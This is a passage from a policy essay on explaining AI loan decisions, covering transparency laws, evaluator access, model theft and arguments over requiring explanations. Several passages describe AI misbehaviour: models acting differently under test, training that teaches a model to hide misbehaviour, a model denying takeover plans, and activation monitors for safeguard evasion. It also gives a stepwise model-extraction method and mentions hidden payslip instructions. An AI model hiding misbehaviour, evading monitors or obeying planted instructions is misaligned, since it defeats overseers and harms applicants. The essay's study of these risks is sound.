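| GDPR, Article 15 | Shows which personal data the system used, but not the principles it applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Shows that the lender used automated processing, but not how this affected the decision |
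| US credit law | Enough to supply the reasons if a fixed rule made the decision, but not if a model weighed the facts |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Shows the result, but not necessarily the main criteria |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Enough for the logging requirements if the system creates the record automatically and the lender keeps it |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Helps people to monitor the system, but they also need to know its limits and how to interpret its outputs |
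| AI Act, Article 86 | Shows the role of the AI system, and may show the main elements of the decision |
| OCC framework | Helps examiners to reconstruct what happened, but does not supply a missing rationale |
| State frontier-AI laws | May help with incident reports, but does not replace a safety framework |

Article 86 is the least clear of these because "main elements" could mean the facts and criteria the lender considered, or only the ones that determined the decision. A complete record might satisfy the first meaning, but under the second it would have the same gap as under the GDPR.

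None of the laws in the table requires mechanistic interpretability. They describe what people need to know and mostly leave companies to choose how to find it out. A lender could use interpretability to check that its stated reason is true, and a court might find the results persuasive. The lender could also avoid the need for interpretability by using a simple scorecard. Górski reports that banks often prefer simpler models that are accurate enough.

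There is no settled standard for judging the results of mechanistic interpretability, so a regulator could hardly require it now. The EU has already had to postpone its more ordinary requirements for high-risk AI because the standards weren't ready. Lan and colleagues point to standards in other fields, such as biology's minimum reporting rules for certain genetic experiments and GRADE, a system medical researchers use to rate how certain their evidence is. But they warn against treating any future interpretability guidelines as a checklist that proves an explanation correct.

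## Who may see the internals, and what secrecy protects

Suppliers sometimes answer a request for explanation by saying that they can't hand their model to the world. Few of the people asking want them to. "Exposing the internals" can mean any of four acts:

- publishing the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models
- showing weights, code or documents to an authority that must keep them confidential
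- letting an evaluator run experiments on the model on the developer's premises
- proving one fact about the model, for instance with a zero-knowledge proof, and showing nothing else

### How far each reason for secrecy reaches

Companies give five main reasons for keeping internals secret. All five count against publication, but most count for much less against the other three acts:

| Reason for secrecy | Publishing | Showing an authority | Evaluator on the premises | Proving a fact |
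|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Strong | Weak if officials must keep them | Moderate, since evaluators learn methods | Very weak |
| Theft and misuse of weights | Strong if the model is dangerous | Moderate if the authority holds a copy | Weak | Very weak |
| Gaming of a known rule | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Privacy | Strong if the training data were personal | Moderate | Moderate | Very weak |
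| Copying from answers | Copying becomes unnecessary | Weak | Weak if the developer limits queries | Weak, unless the proof comes with an explanation |

Trade secrets cause the most trouble in practice. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the main dispute between developers and evaluators is over information that a company considers crucial intellectual property but that can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks. An evaluator who can't copy the model's weights may still learn which training method worked. Confidentiality agreements help. In the EU, a company can't use a trade secret to withhold an explanation from a court or data protection authority.

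Someone who steals a model's weights can train the safeguards out and run the model where nobody is watching. This is a good reason not to publish a model that helps people break into computers, but a poor reason to hide a credit scorecard. Giving copies to outsiders also creates more places to steal from, and evaluators are already targets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. These incidents support having evaluators work on the developer's machines more than they support keeping evaluators out.

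Applicants could game a lender's rule if they knew it. If they know that a lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed 45% of income, some will move a debt to a spouse for a week. If the model's weights were published, applicants could game it more effectively by testing unlimited versions of an application until they found wording that gets a loan approved. This risk is no reason to keep the rule from an examiner, since she isn't applying for a loan. Gaming also isn't always bad, since an applicant who learns the limit and pays off her debts has done what the lender wants.

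The privacy at stake is mostly that of third parties. Language models can memorise passages of their training text, so a model trained on a lender's old applications might reproduce customers' details for anyone with the weights. Privacy doesn't justify withholding an applicant's own data from her.

A competitor can send a model many questions and train another model on the replies. Keeping the weights and other internals secret does not prevent this kind of copying, and explanations can make it much easier.

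### How explanations leak a model

Suppose the lender used a simple score on 24 features:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₄x₂₄ + b

The rule has 25 unknown numbers, the 24 weights and b. A rival who sees only scores can find them with 25 queries. An application with every feature set to zero returns b, and an application with only feature k set to 1 returns w_k + b. If the lender also sends a gradient explanation, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes, the rival needs only one explanation and one score. For a linear score, the list gives the 24 weights, and the rival can then calculate b = f(x) − (w₁x₁ + … + w₂₄x₂₄).

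Milli and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to small neural networks with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ v_i · max(0, a_i · x)

Each unit i is either active or contributes zero, and the gradient is the sum of v_i · a_i over the active units. The attack works roughly like this:

1. Request gradients at points along a line through the space of possible applications.
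2. While the same units stay active, the gradient doesn't change. If it differs between two points, keep halving the distance between them until only one unit switches.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The difference is that unit's v_i · a_i, apart from its sign.
4. Repeat for the other units, and use the model's scores to settle the signs.

For h units, this takes on the order of h log h gradient queries and scores if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent. Without gradients, it takes at least on the order of d × h ordinary queries, where d is the number of features. With 24 features and 16 units, ignoring constant factors, that is about 44 with gradients and 384 without.

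*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks through explanations, reports that for a network that recognises handwritten digits, an attacker needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. On two larger image networks, gradients still cut the number of queries about tenfold, though for a lower accuracy.

Counterfactuals also leak information about the decision rule. Each one describes the nearest application that would have succeeded, which lies on the border between refusal and approval. The survey covers attacks that use these border points to recover decision trees exactly.

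These results are a weak excuse for a lender to refuse to explain its decisions. A full list of weights reveals the most about the model but is of little use to ordinary applicants. "With 2 more in income, you would have got the loan" is more helpful to an applicant and reveals only one point on the boundary between approval and refusal. A rival would need many fake applications to map the rest, and a lender can notice those. A few gradients also aren't enough to rebuild a language model's billions of weights. People copy these models by imitating their output, and reasoning traces are the most useful output to imitate.

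### Why developers withhold full reasoning traces

A reasoning trace shows the steps to an answer, so a model trained to imitate another learns more from its traces than from its answers alone. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said it would show users a summary instead of the raw trace. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring traces. To keep the monitoring option, OpenAI had to leave the traces untrained, and it didn't want to show users untrained reasoning directly.

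Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning trace in February 2025, but moved to summaries of long traces with Claude 4 that May. Its documentation says the summaries prevent misuse. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Withholding the original trace is therefore only a partial defence, since a copier can ask for a new one.

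Both companies' reasons concern users and competitors, and developers do show raw traces to evaluators. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models with access to their reasoning traces. The lender with a rented model is neither a member of the public nor an evaluator, and usually gets only the summary. It could ask for a contract under which the supplier stores each full trace, gives the lender a hash of it at the time of the decision, and shows the trace to a court or an examiner in a dispute. Whoever has to decide whether the refusal was lawful could then read the trace, while the supplier still kept it from competitors.

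### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues set out the case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They distinguish three kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs |
| White-box | Can also examine weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further |
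| Outside-the-box | Sees how the developer made and uses the model: methods, code, data, documentation, internal test results |

White-box access lets an auditor run stronger attacks. Suppose she wants to know whether someone could get a loan by changing a word in an uploaded payslip. If the payslip has 100 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 50,000, there are about 5 million ways to change one token. With black-box access, she has to try them individually. White-box access lets her use the gradients from a single run to estimate the effect of all 5 million, then try the few hundred that look most promising. She can also train the model a little further to see whether it has an ability that prompts failed to bring out.

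Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are also poor at showing why a system fails. A lender's system might consist of a model and a filter that blocks refusals mentioning nationality. The auditor sees only the combined output, so she may conclude that the model is fair when the filter has hidden the evidence that it isn't. She could learn about the filter from design documents, so outside-the-box access can be valuable even without access to the weights. She can also use the developer's own test results to decide where to look.

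*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) seems to take the opposite side, defending black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. An auditor can put the same fifty thousand applications through a scorecard or a language model and compare the results. Repeating a question is easy with an AI system, while a human loan officer would get tired or suspicious. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the same system that customers get and it doesn't behave differently under test.

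"Necessary" and "insufficient" are compatible, so the disagreement is over how much more to demand. One reason for restraint is that white-box work needs specialists, computing and many hours per case. In the comparison of tools for finding hidden behaviour, text-only methods also did better than methods that used the internals. Security is another reason, though Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards that would keep the weights where they are.

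Black-box tests can show whether refusals rise in certain postcodes, and they are the most economical place for a bank examiner to start. They are less likely to reveal behaviour that nobody has thought to test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much outside the test settings. White-box access gives auditors more ways to search, though it doesn't remove that problem. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access and methods they had, which takes little effort. A finding of no discrimination is much stronger from an auditor who could examine the training data than from one who could only send a thousand queries.

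### Between secrecy and publication

The simplest compromise is a secure room where the evaluator works at the developer's computers and takes away only notes. OpenAI did this for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they at first had only two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice. Too little time can limit an investigation as much as withheld files can. A developer can also lend the evaluator a secured computer that holds the model, but the developer must then trust the hardware.

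A developer can give an evaluator remote access to internals through an interface. The evaluator sends in the refused application, and the developer's server returns the activations at a chosen layer. She can also name a feature to suppress and receive the model's new answer. She could test an attribution graph this way without receiving the weights. But activations, like explanations, leak information about the model. Many parts of a transformer multiply their input by a table of weights. If such a part takes in 5,000 numbers, anyone who sees its inputs and outputs for 5,000 sufficiently different cases can calculate the whole table. The developer therefore has to limit and log the requests, or trust the evaluator.

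#### Evaluators inside the company

The most extensive form of outside access is embedding, in which outside evaluators work in the developer's offices for weeks or months, with access to staff and internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR "employee-like" access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. It plans three tiers of evaluators. Reuters reports that those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in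 the middle and top tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier.

OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms of three of the arrangements differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
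| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, researchers | A handful of models with raw traces, selected evaluations, many transcripts |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | What OpenAI holds back for technical, security or property reasons | Anything OpenAI declines to add on request |
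| Publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Because Anthropic doesn't share its model architecture with METR, METR can't look up whether a model's design requires it to use reasoning traces. METR can still test how much the model uses them.

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. But it negotiated the right to report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and it will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't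 keep Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research can't publish information based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. This protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence of its own staff. Staff may already be cautious. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

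Evaluators also differ in their financial ties to the companies they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

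#### Secret evidence, public conclusions

In November 2026, METR published two results from an earlier high-access project at Anthropic, and they are the best evidence so far of what such access produces. For the main one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, because the agreement let it redact any non-public information. The embedded arrangement allows only narrowly defined redactions, so later reports may include more evidence.

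Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. That is a better reason than commercial advantage alone, though readers can't judge how much of the redacted material it covers.

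The arrangement hasn't stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) wrote in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

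Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, doubts that this is enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that "auditing" suggests a settled standard, which research on losing control of AI does not have. An accountant can check secret books because everyone agrees on how to keep books. If experts must instead weigh ambiguous evidence, other researchers have to see that evidence before they can develop standards. Her argument applies equally to an expert who reports that a lender's model has no "postcode" features but is not allowed to show the graph. It applies much less to counting refusals by postcode, because the method is public even if the applications are not.

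### What authorities can demand

Embedded evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission compel access, but only from providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the developer behind the lender's supplier. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover supervised access to them.

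The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect any trade secrets and source code they receive. Article 74 is stricter about access to high-risk systems such as the lender's. A national authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other tests and documents have proved insufficient.

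The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree, with exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, to its reasoning traces and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can provide this access through an interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, so they can comply without sending their weights anywhere.

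American arrangements are mostly voluntary. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that in August 2024 the two companies agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC notes that the funding, level of access and reporting structure were still undecided.

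The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) advises federal agencies buying language models to avoid, "where practicable", requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Agencies must instead request an acceptable use policy, summary documents on the model, system or data, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. If they need more, they can ask about system prompts, training activities and the results of bias tests. Casper and colleagues call this kind of access "outside-the-box", and it is probably more useful to a buyer than a file of weights. The Department of Energy (2026) added the guidance to its procurement rules in May.

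The guidance covers what agencies ask for when they buy a language model. It expressly excludes regulation of AI outside government and assessments of a provider that is under investigation, so it should not be cited as a federal policy against inspecting models. The ­phrase "where practicable" also allows exceptions, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it. It does not forbid a bank examiner to ask for a lender's model internals if she thinks she needs them.

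## Should every output have to be explainable?

Existing laws require reasons for some outputs and only records for others. A stricter rule would prohibit using any output unless an explanation of it is on record.

The rule's effect depends largely on how a regulator reads it. An output is any answer, decision or action, so in the loan case the rule covers the refusal, the letter to the applicant and the model's request to the calculator. Using an output means acting on it, so the lender needs the explanation before sending the letter. The explanation has to name the main factors that actually produced the output, so a list of steps is not enough.

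If the regulator accepted any convincing account, the lender could easily comply by having the model write a one-sentence justification for every output, but nobody would learn whether the justifications were true. If the regulator required true accounts, the lender couldn't comply while using a language model, because no method yet reliably finds the cause of most outputs. The strict rule would in effect ban language models from loan decisions and from most of their other work. Whether such a ban is justified depends on what the explanations are for.

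### Being able to object

The applicant's argument runs like this:

1. A person can contest a decision only if she knows the reasons for it.
2. Nobody should be subject to an important decision that she can't contest.
3. So important decisions about people must come with reasons.

The first premise is a little too strong. Even without reasons, she could ask a member of staff to decide her case afresh, or ask for the data the lender used and look for mistakes. But she couldn't tell whether objecting was worth the trouble or which papers to bring. If she knows that her debts were the problem, she can send proof that she has repaid one of the loans. The argument still works, because reasons make it much easier to object.

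The need to contest decisions justifies requiring reasons only for important decisions about people. Nobody wants to contest a model's request to a calculator or its summary of an internal email.

### Mistakes that accuracy scores miss

Explanations can also reveal faults in a system that scores well on tests. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the X-ray equipment, not the patient's lungs or bones. Such a network may do well on test images from the same hospitals but badly where the equipment is different.

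In another case, a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had kept more of them alive. The prediction was correct for patients who got that treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who could leave would have sent home people in great danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read, because they could correct the weight it gave to asthma.

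The network predicted deaths under existing care, as it was meant to, and the hospital should not use it for anything else without a new test. But someone has to notice that the other use is a different task, and the odd result for asthma made the difference obvious.

Reviewers don't need an explanation of every output to find a bad shortcut in a system's reasoning. If the shortcut appears in one explanation in ten, a reviewer who reads 44 at random has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in one in a hundred, she has to read 459 for the same chance. This assumes that the explanations are faithful and that she recognises the shortcut, but explaining every output would require the same assumptions. The argument supports explaining a large enough random sample of outputs before release, and another whenever the system changes.

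### Making illegible systems expensive

A third argument for the rule is about its effect on developers. It comes from a proposal, written when GPT-4 was current, for an alternative to pausing AI development. Its author had little sympathy for refused borrowers, and suspected many of them of wanting a scapegoat for their own poor decisions. But the author thought that a duty to explain might reduce the risk from AI systems that escape human control:

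1. It costs more to explain a system that thinks in inhuman concepts than one that people can hope to understand.
2. Systems that think in inhuman concepts are harder to align, that is, to make them pursue what people intend.
3. Developers avoid costs when they can.
4. So a duty to explain would steer developers towards systems that are easier to align.

Specialised, well-vetted AI systems would help to produce the explanations, rather than the system itself. They would help to choose features of the input or of the system's internal state, change them and see whether the answer changed.

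The proposal's first example is a photograph of a leather oak, which a system has to classify as a bush or a tree. Changing one pixel at a time and recording which changes flip the answer would produce an unreadable list. The author asked GPT-4 for better features to vary, and it suggested height, trunk diameter, branch structure and leaf structure. The author had thought of height and species, because species helps predict how tall a plant will grow, but judged GPT-4's list better.

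To run the test, an investigator would need an automatic way to find out what height the system assigns to the plant. That height might also depend on the preceding conversation, such as whether someone had just asked about Christmas trees or poison oak. Developers who had to document such effects would have a reason to reduce them.

The second example is the question "do you plan to take over the world?" Rewording the question would not do much to explain the answer, which probably depends on things outside the question. The system might expect to fail, its morality might forbid the attempt, or it might not have been asked to try. It might also answer "no" because saying "yes" would be unwise. GPT-4 suggested varying the system's programming, its lack of ambition and its ethical constraints, but the author saw no realistic way to do that in an experiment. The author would instead look for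 the system's belief about whether it would succeed, alter that belief artificially and ask the question again.

This test could backfire, since a system that suddenly expected to succeed at conquering the world might try to do it. The author thought it safer for that to happen while the developers were watching than unexpectedly, though still not very safe. Developers might also claim to have found the belief when they hadn't. Researchers have since changed simple facts inside a model, such as which state it uses to answer a question about a capital. A belief about its chances of conquering the world would be much harder to find, and failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the model didn't have it.

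The author expected any such law to be too broad or full of loopholes, and thought a strong one would be politically impossible until an unexpected event alarmed people. In the end, the author gave only a lukewarm endorsement.

Requiring every output to be explainable would probably steer developers towards legible systems only if regulators can recognise and reject bad explanations. Otherwise it favours systems that write explanations that look good, and rewarding good-looking reasoning in training can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. Regulators could discourage illegible designs more directly with rules about design, such as the disclosure of opaque serial depth that Redwood Research proposes.

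### Using a model that needs no explanation

Rudin wants readable models for high-stakes decisions and doesn't consider explanations of black boxes an adequate substitute. She argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and people could use it instead. If one explanation in ten is wrong, nobody can trust any particular one.

The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data that come in tables with meaningful columns. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as a model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

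- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
- The person has more than three earlier offences.

An algorithm derived these rules from the data, and a judge can check them in a few seconds. COMPAS is also prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the items, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, changing the algorithm changed the accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

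She suggests two possible rules. The stronger one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require a company that sells a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The loan is a good case for either rule, and Rudin mentions credit scoring as a possible application. Most of what the lender knows about an applicant is already in a table. Under her stronger rule, the lender would have to build a scorecard from its past loans, compare its errors with the language model's, and use the scorecard if the two were equally accurate. Her evidence applies much less to drafting letters or to agents that write software, where no readable model is nearly as capable as a language model. The stronger rule would still allow a black box for those tasks, and the demand for an explanation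 would arise again.

### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

The best-known argument against requiring explanations comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. They have also harmed patients by trusting a plausible explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

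One argument against requiring explanations is that when people understand the causes in a field poorly, careful tests are better evidence than explanations. A rule that ranks explanations above tests will lead people to reject systems that work. If an unexplained model detects more tumours than an explainable one, a hospital that chooses the explainable one will miss tumours that the other would have detected.

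But aspirin is acceptable because doctors have tested it on people, and a lender can't easily run an equivalent test. It learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. It could find out by approving a few of them at random, though this would cost money. Even in medicine, a slightly less accurate model might do more good if doctors and patients understand it, because doctors have to interpret its predictions and patients have to act on them.

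The comparison with medicine is also weaker when someone is contesting a decision than when a developer is judging safety. A doctor and a patient normally want the same result, but a lender and a refused applicant may not. Evidence that the system is right on average doesn't help the applicant show that it was wrong about her. The medical argument is strong, though, for a developer deciding whether a system is safe to release. Requiring trials, as drug regulators do, is a better model for that decision than requiring an explanation of how the system works.

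### The standard for people

Nobody can read a loan officer's neurons, yet banks have let loan officers refuse people for centuries. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions have to meet an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in order to reject it:

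1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that they should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, that concern is a mistake.

Some research supports the idea that people misjudge how transparent others are. Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans make decisions, according to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society.

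The first premise is doubtful for language models, because the ways we can check a model's explanations differ from the ways we can check a person's. But the second would fail even if the first were true. If loan officers are just as opaque, one could conclude that banks should demand more of both. There are also reasons to demand more of the machine. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants he sees, while a model with the same prejudice may decide every application the lender receives. A model is also much easier to test than a loan officer, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence about it that we couldn't get about a person. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, for two kinds of situation.

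The double standard is smaller in lending than it appears from this debate, because American lenders have to give specific reasons for a refusal whether a clerk or a computer made it. But the comparison with people does count against the strict rule, because no employer makes its staff record a true cause for every sentence they write. Employers ask for reasons when something important depends on them.

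### Explanations that persuade without informing

Experiments suggest that explaining an output may simply make people more willing to accept it, although they often want the explanation to help them decide whether to rely on the output. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people do tasks from three datasets with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

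*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a similar test with a language model. Secondary-school graduates each received eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek-R1, and half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

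The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups, which saw different explanations:

| What the group saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and an argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and the full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
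| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a model's full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly as many wrong ones, so their judgement improved. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, make people accept more answers regardless of correctness, and that only arguments both for and against an answer improve judgement. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but by less than four percentage points for wrong ones. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 answers, and chance alone would often produce gaps of four or even seven points.

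Another result is more troubling for a rule that requires explanations. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the full traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not have reported how R1 reached its answers. A lender that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction might well choose the kind least connected to the decision.

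Other studies of language models point the same way, though some results are more hopeful. In a user study of systems that answer from retrieved documents, *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers, and that some participants ignored the explanations when they felt sure of the subject. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that sources helped people rely less on wrong answers. Inconsistencies within an explanation can also alert readers to a mistake. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

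So the effect depends heavily on what the explanation contains. A clerk who approves the lender's refusals would probably find the arguments for and against each refusal, with links to the credit file, more useful than a fluent paragraph in favour. An applicant faces a different danger, because even a false explanation, if persuasive, may convince her that objecting is pointless.

### A million good explanations and the next input

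Explanations of past outputs are weak evidence of what a system will do on new inputs. Suppose a lender has correctly explained 1,000 decisions chosen at random and found nothing wrong. The true rate of bad decisions could be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain no bad decisions about 5% of the time. A lender with 2,000 applications a day would make about six bad decisions daily at that rate. The sample is even less informative about attacks, because someone who hides an instruction in a payslip doesn't choose the wording at random.

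Explaining each step separately can also miss a danger that comes from many steps combined. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent might have run a harmless-looking search because another agent had asked for help. An accurate explanation of that search would not have revealed the attack.

Supporters of the strict rule can answer that it doesn't depend on prediction. It requires every output to be explained before anyone uses it, so the lender would catch the hidden instruction when the payslip arrived. That works if the explanation is faithful and a person or program checks it in time.

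#### How many reviewers it would take

The number of reviewer hours a day is simply the number of outputs multiplied by the minutes each review takes, divided by 60. With invented but plausible figures, and reviewers who read for seven hours a day:

| What needs a review | Outputs a day | Minutes each | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's final decisions | 2,000 | 5 | 167 | 24 |
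| All the lender's outputs, at 30 per application | 60,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 286 |
| Every reply from a popular chatbot | 10 million | 2 | 333,333 | About 48,000 |

A lender could pay 24 people to review its decisions, but that might defeat the purpose of automating them. Almost 300 reviewers would make no sense for 2,000 loans, and the chatbot company would need the workforce of a large corporation. Nearly all the explanations would be for harmless outputs, so reviewers who read them all day would probably stop noticing the harmful ones.

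Software can do much of the checking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which programs examine a model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

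That is affordable for many uses, so the volume of outputs doesn't rule out checking all of them. But the system checks for signs of a few serious kinds of misbehaviour, such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. It doesn't establish why the model produced each ordinary output, and most outputs never reach an investigator. Detection of this kind is probably what a developer needs at this scale.

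### Narrower rules

Most of the arguments for the strict rule support something less. The main alternatives would have required quite different things of the lender:

| Rule | What the lender would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Explain every output before use | Find and record the true cause of the refusal, the letter and each tool call, or stop using the language model |
| Prefer readable models | Compare the language model with a scorecard, and use the scorecard if it did equally well |
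| Record everything, give reasons for important decisions | Store the full record of every application, and send tested reasons with every refusal |
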